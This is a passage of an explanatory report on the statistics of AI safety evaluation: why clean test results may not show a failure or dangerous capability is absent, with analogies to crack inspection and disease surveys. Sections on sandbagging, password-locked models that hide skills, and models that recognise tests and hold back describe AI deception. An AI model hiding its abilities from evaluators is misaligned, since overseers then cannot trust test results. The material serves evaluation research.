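Even a weak correlation between prompts in the same family greatly reduces the effective sample size when the families are large. With 25 prompts to a family and a rho of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modelling the correlation directly, but both methods show that clustering makes false certification more likely.

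Sampling several answers to each prompt raises a similar problem. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports a test of 328 harmful prompts, in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Counting by prompt, Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%. This is the rate that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

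Adaptive red teaming produces the largest overcount of trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has made one attempt and therefore run one trial. If the attempt fails, treating the messages as independent trials gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. Treating the whole campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of 95%, so the evaluators can rule out only that such a campaign succeeds more than 95% of the time. A second trial requires a different expert to start again without the first expert's notes.

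Still, one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Kaur's hypothetical campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. When it fails, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a risky rate of 1 in 1,000. The evaluators have to establish the two success rates by some other means, since they can't be inferred from the number of messages.

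Even a correct count supports a claim only about cases like those tested. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) examines when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. It finds that when the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests required depends on a measure of how widely those environments differ.

### Choosing the test in advance

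*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) gives rules for deciding when a result is clean enough to support a negative finding. The rules use a one-sided test. Evaluators choose a threshold rate and assume that the model does the dangerous thing at least that often. They reject this assumption only if it would make the results very improbable. If the model does not do the dangerous thing in any trial, the arithmetic is the same as for the upper bound. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support a negative finding at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

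Such a test can also reject a model that is safe enough. Suppose the threshold is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the evaluators require 2,995 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than required, but it will fail at least once in about 26% of such tests. If the evaluators instead run 4,750 trials and allow one failure, a model at the threshold still has only a 5% chance of passing, but the better model passes 92% of the time. They have to choose this allowance before they see the results, because otherwise they could decide afterwards that one failure was acceptable.

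A sequential test lets evaluators stop as soon as they have enough evidence. After every trial, they calculate how much more probable the results so far would be at a low failure rate, such as 1 in 10,000, than at the threshold of 1 in 1,000. They could stop and pass the model once this ratio reaches 20, because a model that fails at the threshold rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that ratio. Without any failures, the ratio reaches 20 after about 3,300 trials. Each failure divides it by ten, which takes about 2,600 more clean trials to offset. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version of the test reduces the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

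The benefit depends on following the stopping rule. Suppose a developer runs 520 prompts, sees a failure, patches that one case and runs 520 fresh prompts. If the model's failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one clean run in two attempts is 84%, compared with 59% for a single attempt. A report that described only the clean run would mislead readers about the model, even if it described that run accurately.

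*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for hypothesis tests in looser audits, where people decide which cases to examine, and how many, as results come in. These audits often cover only 10 to 50 cases, and the usual tests don't apply because their assumptions fail. The small sample still limits what such an audit can show, since even 50 independent clean cases leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate.

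Testing many capabilities at once also makes at least one false negative more likely. Suppose a model is exactly at the danger threshold for 20 capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each of the 20 tests may be wrong only 0.25% of the time. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, and every test needs twice as many clean trials. Simes's correction is less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a looser threshold to the weaker ones.

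### Software and cars too reliable to prove by testing

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago. For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials, and by the rule of three the failure rate per hour is below 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, reserves its highest level for functions that run continuously with less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on a single machine.

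NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. They also considered ways around the problem, including reliability growth models, which project a future failure rate from the record of past failures and repairs, but found that these models still required too much testing.

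Engineers could also have several teams write separate versions of the same program, so that if one failed, another could still work. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and did so independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Engineers could then test each version for a feasible time and multiply the failure rates. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistics could not establish the reliability of these designs either. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would again take an enormous test. AI developers face the same difficulty when they combine a model's refusals with a separate filter, because a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

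Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing could not validate software of very high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". To see why, suppose someone treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start and then sees n clean trials. For this person, the probability that the next n trials will also be clean is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about one half, so the clean record offers little reassurance about a period of use a thousand times longer.

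Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

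Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore thinks standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Unlike carmakers, AI evaluators can send 100,000 prompts to a model quickly and in parallel. If none of them produces a failure, that is enough to show that the failure is rarer than about 1 in 33,000. But people use AI systems on a far larger scale than they use any one aircraft or car. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures.

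### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Counting passes and failures discards information. Two prompts may both be refused in a test even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use these differences to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They call a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour its elicitation probability.

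Jones and colleagues first measure the elicitation probability of each of several hundred prompts and select the ten highest. The highest probability in a set tends to rise with the number of prompts, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that under suitable conditions the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. They fit this pattern to the ten prompts and extend it to larger sets.

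For example, suppose that the most effective prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most effective in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most effective prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the most effective in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. The evaluators might see no failures among their 1,000 prompts but still have good reason to expect one later.

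Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results on up to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

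The direction of the error matters more than its size to someone deciding whether to release a model, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

There are other reasons for caution. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. The deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times as large as the test, and they did not study deployment prompts that differ from the test prompts.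 They acknowledge that real attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

Later work has improved on the single-sentence measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single answer to each prompt can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When they took only the single most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

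Another AI model judged these answers, and its mistakes could inflate the totals. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. But the same errors would have raised Olmo's figure, which is low enough to suggest a false alarm rate of no more than about 1 in 50,000. These errors therefore probably don't explain most of Llama's increase, unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers.

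Sampling 10,000 answers for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates generally matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 clean samples from the original model would only show the rate was below about 1 in 170.

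Angell and colleagues used the same method to show how much a rate depends on wording. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase. A developer who tested the original wording a hundred thousand times would probably have seen no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so most of the prompts in the 70% were rewordings of requests already represented in the first 30%. Because of this clustering, the result is weaker evidence about requests on new subjects.

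Importance sampling can also give false reassurance if the unsafe version rarely fails in some way that the original does. The sample will then probably contain no failures of that kind, and the estimate will be too low. If one does appear, it receives a huge weight and makes the estimate unstable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the sample contains many failures.

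In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. They periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. They choose these answers using signals from inside the model, which requires more access than an ordinary user has. In their experiments, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

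Forecasts based on extreme values are also sensitive to small samples. Luca Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly very toxic answers become rarer as toxicity rises. With 2,000 prompts, perturbing a model's inputs appeared to change this rate substantially, and the fitted curve passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the apparent change shrank by a factor of 30. Zhou did not test the method of Jones and colleagues, who checked their forecasts against real outcomes. But Zhou's misleading result came from the 100 most toxic answers, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts use only ten prompts.

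A developer comparing these methods also needs a way to score them. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), methods that search for prompts that trigger a failure often find none for the rarest failures, and so estimate the probability as exactly zero. The paper introduces a scoring rule that can handle these zeros and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

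## Showing that the test would have found it

Counting trials helps only if the evaluators would notice the failure or capability when it is present. Industrial inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades in non-destructive evaluation, which includes checking engine parts and airframes for cracks without damaging them. In one common method, an inspector coats the part with fluorescent dye, cleans the surface and looks for dye left in cracks. Other methods use ultrasound, magnetic particles or eddy currents (electric currents that a crack disturbs). Before anyone relies on a report of "no crack", the inspectors have to show how often their method finds cracks that are there.

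### The largest crack an inspection can miss

The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) explains how to show that an inspection method would find a crack. Inspectors examine a mix of specimens, some with cracks of known size and some with none. Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so the result is a curve that gives the probability of detection for each size. This probability is the method's sensitivity, so sensitivity can be stated only for a particular crack size.

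Suppose that in trials a method finds half of all 1 mm cracks, 90% of 2 mm cracks and 99% of 3 mm cracks. Engineers use a90 for the size that a method finds 90% of the time, which here is 2 mm. But these rates come from a limited number of specimens, so the true a90 may be larger. Engineers therefore quote a more cautious figure, a90/95, which would exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. If a90/95 is 2.6 mm, a clean inspection is good evidence that the part has no crack of that size or larger, but poor evidence that it has no 1 mm crack.

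The Department of Defense wants inspectors to determine "the largest crack the system can miss", though they might prefer to advertise the smallest crack they have ever found. AI developers often describe the subtle weaknesses their red teams discovered, which is the equivalent of the smallest crack. Someone relying on a negative result needs to know what the same team could have missed.

The handbook's conditions for a demonstration are strict:

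- The specimens should include at least 60 cracks if the method only gives a yes or no, or 40 if it also measures the strength of a signal. There should be at least three times as many places without a crack.
- Most of the cracks should be near the size where detection becomes reliable. Cracks that everyone finds, or that nobody finds, provide little information.
- The specimens should have the same shape, material and surface finish as the real parts. Notches cut by a machine are not enough to show how the equipment responds to cracks that grew through metal fatigue.
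- The organisers should choose inspectors at random from those who will do the work, and should not use only the best one. The inspectors should not know which specimens have cracks.
- Nobody should tune the procedure to get a high score. Anyone who changes the procedure afterwards has to demonstrate the effect of the change.

The places without a crack are there to catch false alarms. In NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) point out that an inspector who called every part cracked would achieve a 100% probability of detection.

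Pooling results from different kinds of part can also mislead. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, an analyst combines data from four engine disks and gets an a90/95 of 0.132 inches (about 3.4 mm), but the average detection curve doesn't represent any of the four disks. Similarly, if an AI evaluation finds 90% of hidden hacking skills and 30% of hidden biology skills, its average sensitivity of 60% is wrong for both.

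ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* explains that even when a spacecraft part passes inspection, NASA requires designers to assume it has flaws too small for the inspection to detect, and to show that it would survive its service life anyway. An AI developer could similarly assume that a model has a dangerous ability just below the level the evaluation would have detected, and check that its safeguards could cope with that.

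### Twenty-nine cracks out of twenty-nine

NASA requires a 90% probability of detecting a flaw, with 95% confidence, when inspectors examine metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crewed spacecraft. Koshti and colleagues describe this rule as it stood in version B of NASA-STD-5009, since replaced by *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023). Under version B, inspectors using a non-standard method could either plot the probability of detection across flaw sizes or pick one target size and test the method on at least 29 flaws of that size.

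The number 29 comes from the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Suppose that a method finds exactly 90% of flaws of the target size. If the results are independent, the chance that it finds all 29 is

0.9^29 = 0.047

A method that finds at most 90% of flaws has less than a 5% chance of finding all 29. With 28 flaws the chance would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. If the organisers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need 46 flaws.

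This test often fails good methods. A method that finds 95% of flaws has a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one that finds 99% has a 75% chance. A perfect score also applies only to flaws of the target size and, in NASA's scheme, only to that inspector using that method.

Twenty-nine realistic flaws can be hard to make. Koshti and colleagues propose a way to use fewer, with tables that start at ten, for methods that measure a signal. If ten flaws all give signals far above the detection threshold, that is stronger evidence than ten detections recorded without signal strength. But the approach relies on an assumption about how the signals vary, and ten flaws are too few to check it well. AI evaluators could do something similar with scores, since a control model that clears the threshold by a wide margin is stronger evidence than one that barely clears it.

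Demonstrations of sensitivity can be wrong. NASA publishes flaw sizes that certified inspectors should be able to find with its standard inspection methods, without a new demonstration that they can. NASA traced these sizes to studies from the 1970s that used crude statistics, and found that modern analysis would give larger sizes. Many programmes since the Space Shuttle had used the published sizes successfully, but in most cases detection at these sizes was less reliable than the original studies had reported.

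### The fan disk of Flight 232

A method that works in a demonstration can fail in routine use. On 19 July 1989, a fan disk broke apart in an engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the aircraft lost all three hydraulic systems that powered its flight controls and crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died.

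The disk broke because of a fatigue crack that had grown from a defect in the metal. The NTSB (1990) reported that the crack had nearly as many major growth marks as the disk had takeoff and landing cycles, which numbered 15,503. The crack had therefore started very early in the disk's life. The NTSB also counted six maintenance inspections of the disk, including a fluorescent dye inspection that followed the airline's procedures 760 cycles before the crash.

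If each of the six inspections had had an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, the chance of missing it every time would have been one in a million. But the crack was growing throughout, and at the earlier inspections it may have been too small for the method to detect. In that case, those clean results were almost no evidence that the crack was absent.

The NTSB attributed the missed crack to the airline's engine overhaul facility, which had given too little consideration to human factors in its inspections and quality control. Human factors are the ways attention, expectations and working conditions affect what people notice. A laboratory test of the dye alone might not have revealed these problems. In 1996, a fan hub broke on a Delta Air Lines aircraft after another dye inspection had missed a fatigue crack that the NTSB described as "detectable".

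The sensitivity of an AI evaluation also depends on who runs it and how much time they have. If a company measures its red team's sensitivity by giving its best experts three weeks, the figure doesn't apply to a different team with three days.

### Proving that a herd is free of disease

Vets who want to show that a herd or a region is free of an infection usually test a sample of the animals, often with an imperfect test. They have to account for both the size of the sample and the sensitivity of the test. Let P be the prevalence, the share of animals that have the infection, and let Se be the probability that the test detects it in an infected animal. If there are no false alarms, a randomly chosen animal tests positive with probability Se × P. The probability that at least one of n animals tests positive is then

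1 − (1 − Se × P)^n

This is the sensitivity of the whole survey. With a prevalence of 1%, it depends on the test as follows.

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of detecting the infection with 300 animals | Animals needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 90% | 93% | 332 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |

The formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample and that the vets choose animals at random. Under those conditions, the vets can compensate for a mediocre test by testing more animals.

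The vets have to choose the prevalence they want to be able to detect before they see the results. Otherwise, they could make any survey look adequate. With a perfect test, a survey of 100 animals has only a 63% chance of detecting an infection at 1% prevalence but a 95% chance at 3%, so someone with 100 negative results could claim afterwards that 3% had been the target. The vets cannot choose zero, because a single infected animal could always be among those they did not test. The choice should depend on how quickly the disease spreads. A very contagious disease that had been in the herd for months would probably have infected far more than 1% of the animals, so a survey that can detect 1% is enough. For a disease that spreads slowly, the same survey could easily miss a real infection.

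AI evaluators can use the same formula when the software or person grading the answers misses some failures. If 520 prompts produce no recorded failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% with a perfect grader and about 1.15% with a grader that recognises only half of the harmful answers.

This correction works only if the misses are independent. Suppose a disease has two equally likely strains, only one of which is present, and the test always detects one strain and never detects the other. Its average sensitivity is 50%, as in the last row of the table, but testing 598 animals no longer gives a 95% chance of detection, because the chance can't exceed 50% however many animals the vets test. Similarly, many of the faults that make an AI evaluation miss a capability affect every trial in the same way.

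### How an AI evaluation misses a capability

An AI evaluator first has to decide what corresponds to the size of a crack. It might be the share of tasks the model completes, the difficulty of the hardest task it completes, or how much it improves a novice's work. Without a measurable target, nobody can work out how sensitive the test is, and developers' policies often don't supply one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

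Once there is a target, several common faults can hide a capability that reaches it:

- **A weak prompt.** The model may misunderstand the task or give its answer in a form that the grader rejects.
- **Missing tools.** A model may be unable to find a software flaw by reading code but able to find it by running the code. Better tools were part of the reason for GPT-4 Turbo's much higher scores in Project Naptime.
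- **Refusals.** A model that declines to answer a question about viruses scores zero on it, just like a model that doesn't know the answer.
- **A short budget.** If a model completes a task in 5% of attempts, one attempt will miss the ability 95% of the time, while fifty independent attempts will reveal it 92% of the time. A model may also need more time to reason within each attempt.

All of these faults can produce the same low score as real inability. More trials help only with an ability that appears occasionally.

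### Elicitation step by step

Elicitation means removing these faults. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains how to do this for automatically graded capability tests. The network, which includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the UK, the US and Japan, wrote the document for independent evaluators. It leaves the testing of agents to other documents.

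The evaluators first divide the test questions into three separate sets. They use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves, and a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, to try different prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final test and don't look at them until tuning is finished. The International Network counts tuning on the final questions among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If evaluators try a hundred prompts and report the best score on the same questions, the winning prompt may have suited those questions by chance, and the model will look more capable than it is.

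The split weakens negative results because it leaves fewer questions for the final test. From a benchmark of 100 questions, perhaps 25 would remain. If the model answered none of them correctly, its success rate on such questions could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The split percentages are only a starting point, and evaluators with thousands of questions can reserve more of them for the final test.

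During tuning, evaluators rewrite unclear instructions, adjust the format and vary how much the model reasons before it answers. They also decide how many attempts to allow and whether one success is enough to pass, which changes what the score measures. When a user could attempt a dangerous task repeatedly, success in any attempt is usually more relevant than the average success rate. Evaluators should record every change, including those they discarded, with the reason for it and its effect.

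Evaluators also need to record whether the model's safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get around them. To find out what a model can do, rather than what it will do when asked, they may need a version that does not refuse. A test with the safeguards on measures the model and safeguards together, so it can't support a claim that the model itself lacks the ability.

The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failed or strange attempts. Transcripts can show that a model misread the instructions, formatted its answer badly or refused in a subtle way. For large tests, evaluators can use another model to search the transcripts, but they should check a sample of its judgements against human judgements, and do the same for any model that grades the answers.

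The fault may also lie in how the model is served. The same model can have different capabilities at two companies because one has compressed its parameters or reduced the amount of text it can handle. Evaluators should compare their scores on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. With two to five questions, though, this check can catch only large faults.

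These steps remove known causes of false negatives, but they do not measure the test's sensitivity. Readers still have to know which steps the evaluators took, and developers have tended to leave this out of their reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave full details of the elicitation for any test.

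### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators can always try one more prompt or tool, so they need a rule for when to stop. For misuse, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the rule that elicitation should match what people who would misuse the model could realistically do. If the public can reach a model only through a company's website, evaluators need to at least match a determined user with time, money and publicly available tools. If anyone can download the model's parameters, evaluators also need to train it further, because an attacker could do the same.

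Suppose the people of concern could spend £100,000 and six months getting a model to help them, while the evaluators spent £5,000 and a week. A negative result would be some evidence that amateurs couldn't get the model's help, but only weak evidence that the people of concern couldn't. The evaluators would have to argue that their advantages, such as access to a version of the model that never refuses, made up for having less money and time.

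Attackers may also have access to a model for years, while evaluators test it once, with the tools available at the time. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can change the threat even if the model stays the same. They argue that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Evaluators should therefore set the detection target somewhat below the dangerous level.

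This rule covers only misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart's objection about models acting on their own initiative still stands.

### Positive controls

Elicitation can be thorough and still fail, so evaluators need to check it against a known case. The simplest positive control is to submit a correct solution to the task and see whether the grader accepts it, which doesn't require a model. If the grader rejects the solution, every model will score zero whatever its ability.

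The control for the whole procedure is a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes q1 for the probability that the procedure finds the capability in a model that has it, and q0 for the probability that it raises an alarm about an acceptable model. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is then (1 − q1) / (1 − q0). According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect them.

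A few successes do not establish a high rate. If evaluators test five control models and detect the capability in all five, the lowest sensitivity compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies

q1^5 = 0.05

which gives 55%. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of controls. The last column starts from a 20% chance that a new model has the capability and shows what remains after a negative result, if the sensitivity is only at the lower limit and there are no false alarms.

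| Control models, all detected | Lowest sensitivity supported at 95% confidence | Chance that the capability is present after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 55% | 10% |
| 10 | 74% | 6% |
| 29 | 90% | 2.4% |
| 59 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.2% |

The lower limit is deliberately cautious. If every sensitivity from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely at the start, the expected sensitivity after five successes out of five is about 86%. For most decisions, that is a fairer single estimate than 55%. But a regulator who needs a sensitivity of 99% would have to see 299 successes in a row, and nobody has 299 suitable control models. For the most serious dangers, then, controls alone can't show that a test is sensitive enough.

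Running the test many times on the same few models is no substitute for testing more models. The Department of Defense warns against the equivalent in inspection, with the example of estimating the proportion of red apples in a barrel. If five people agree that one apple is red, they have confirmed its colour but learned no more about the rest of the barrel than one person would have. Similarly, fifty runs on one control model give a good estimate of the detection rate for that model, but little evidence about the rate for other models.

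The choice of controls matters as much as their number. The most useful control is a model just above the danger threshold, because even a weak test would detect the capability in a leading model that far exceeds it. The control should also resemble the model under test, since a prompt that works well on one company's models may work badly on another's. The measured q1 will be too high if the model under test recognises tests and holds back but the controls do not.

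The other rate, q0, is harder to measure because the evaluators have to know that a model is acceptable. Where q0 can't be estimated, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, a cautious choice because it makes the negative result look weaker. Suppose a procedure detects all five of its controls and raises no alarm on 15 acceptable models. At 95% confidence, q1 could be as low as 55% and q0 as high as 18%. Using both limits gives a likelihood ratio of 0.55, so even after the procedure has made no mistakes on 20 models, a negative result might not halve the odds of danger.

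False alarms in AI evaluations have several causes. A model may find the answers online or exploit a fault in the grading, and pass without having the skill. Further training meant to elicit a skill can instead teach it to the model. Evaluators therefore have to treat their acceptable models the same way as the others.

### Models with a planted capability

Researchers can make their own controls by taking a model with a known skill and training it to hide that skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Further training on a few high-quality examples was often enough, and it could also unlock skills the examples didn't cover. When the researchers could score the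 model's answers but had no good examples to train it on, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) still often worked, but less reliably.

The weakness matters most for the strongest models. Recovering a hidden skill from examples requires someone to produce good ones, and perhaps nobody can if the model's skill exceeds that of every available expert.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built ordinary password-locked models and others whose hidden skill was harder to recover. They made the second kind with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered the skill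 of the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who had validated a prompting method on multiple-choice questions would therefore have seen it work on the controls and still missed the circuit-broken models' programming skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tested for false alarms. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance, so this form of elicitation had a high q1 in this experiment. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. With only five models, even a perfect record on the underperforming ones would support a lower bound on sensitivity of less than 55%.

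These controls have the same drawback as machined notches in inspection. Researchers plant the hidden skill by a known method, and it may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model hides or fails to show without their intervention. The experiments are better at exposing weak methods than at certifying good ones. If prompting can't recover a planted skill, it is unwise to rely on prompting to find one that nobody knows about.

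### When the test is too easy or too hard

A test can also fail because its tasks are too hard or too easy. If even a very capable model fails every task, the test can't distinguish it from a weak one, and if several models pass nearly every task, the test can't show which is more capable. Developers often take the lack of a difference between a new model and its predecessor as reassurance, so a test on which both score near the maximum can produce a false negative.

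Reed and colleagues describe a likely example involving SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI's report on o3 used a format in which the model had to pick one correct answer. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better at this work. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, where the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

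The scores may have reached a ceiling at 59% because a test can stop distinguishing between models well below a perfect score. This can happen, for example, if the remaining questions are ambiguous or need something that neither model has. Partial knowledge may also be enough to pick one answer, while the harder format gives no credit for it. OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format is a plausible but unproven explanation of the difference. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that the model had not improved, but the second pair suggests that it had.

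If a model already matches experts on a test, the test can't rule out expert ability, however small the improvement over the previous model. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with experts. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test.

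METR has met the same limit with longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Models with time horizons of 20 and 60 hours might both be reported as "at least 16 hours". That result would be enough to show that a model can do a day's work alone. But if the danger threshold were a 40-hour week, METR's tasks could not rule out that either model had reached it, however often METR ran them. METR would need longer tasks, and skilled people would first have to complete them so that METR knew how long they took.

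## Showing that enough of the possible cases were examined

A test can find a flaw only where someone applies it. An inspector whose method detects 99% of cracks will still miss a crack in a part they never inspect. Coverage is the fraction of possible cases that the evaluators examined, so calculating it requires a list of the cases they could have examined. A report that gives only the number of prompts they ran, such as 10,000, leaves out that list.

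Search-and-rescue teams keep coverage and sensitivity apart with a formula:

probability of success = probability that the target is in the searched area × probability of detecting it there

Suppose a hiker is missing in a valley, and there is a 50% chance that she is in the half that searchers cover. If they would detect her there 90% of the time, the search has a 45% chance of success. If it fails, there is a 91% chance that she is in the other half. A second, more careful pass over the same half that raised detection from 90% to 99% would raise the overall chance of success only to 49.5%. Searching half of the remaining ground at the same 90% detection rate would raise it to 67.5%.

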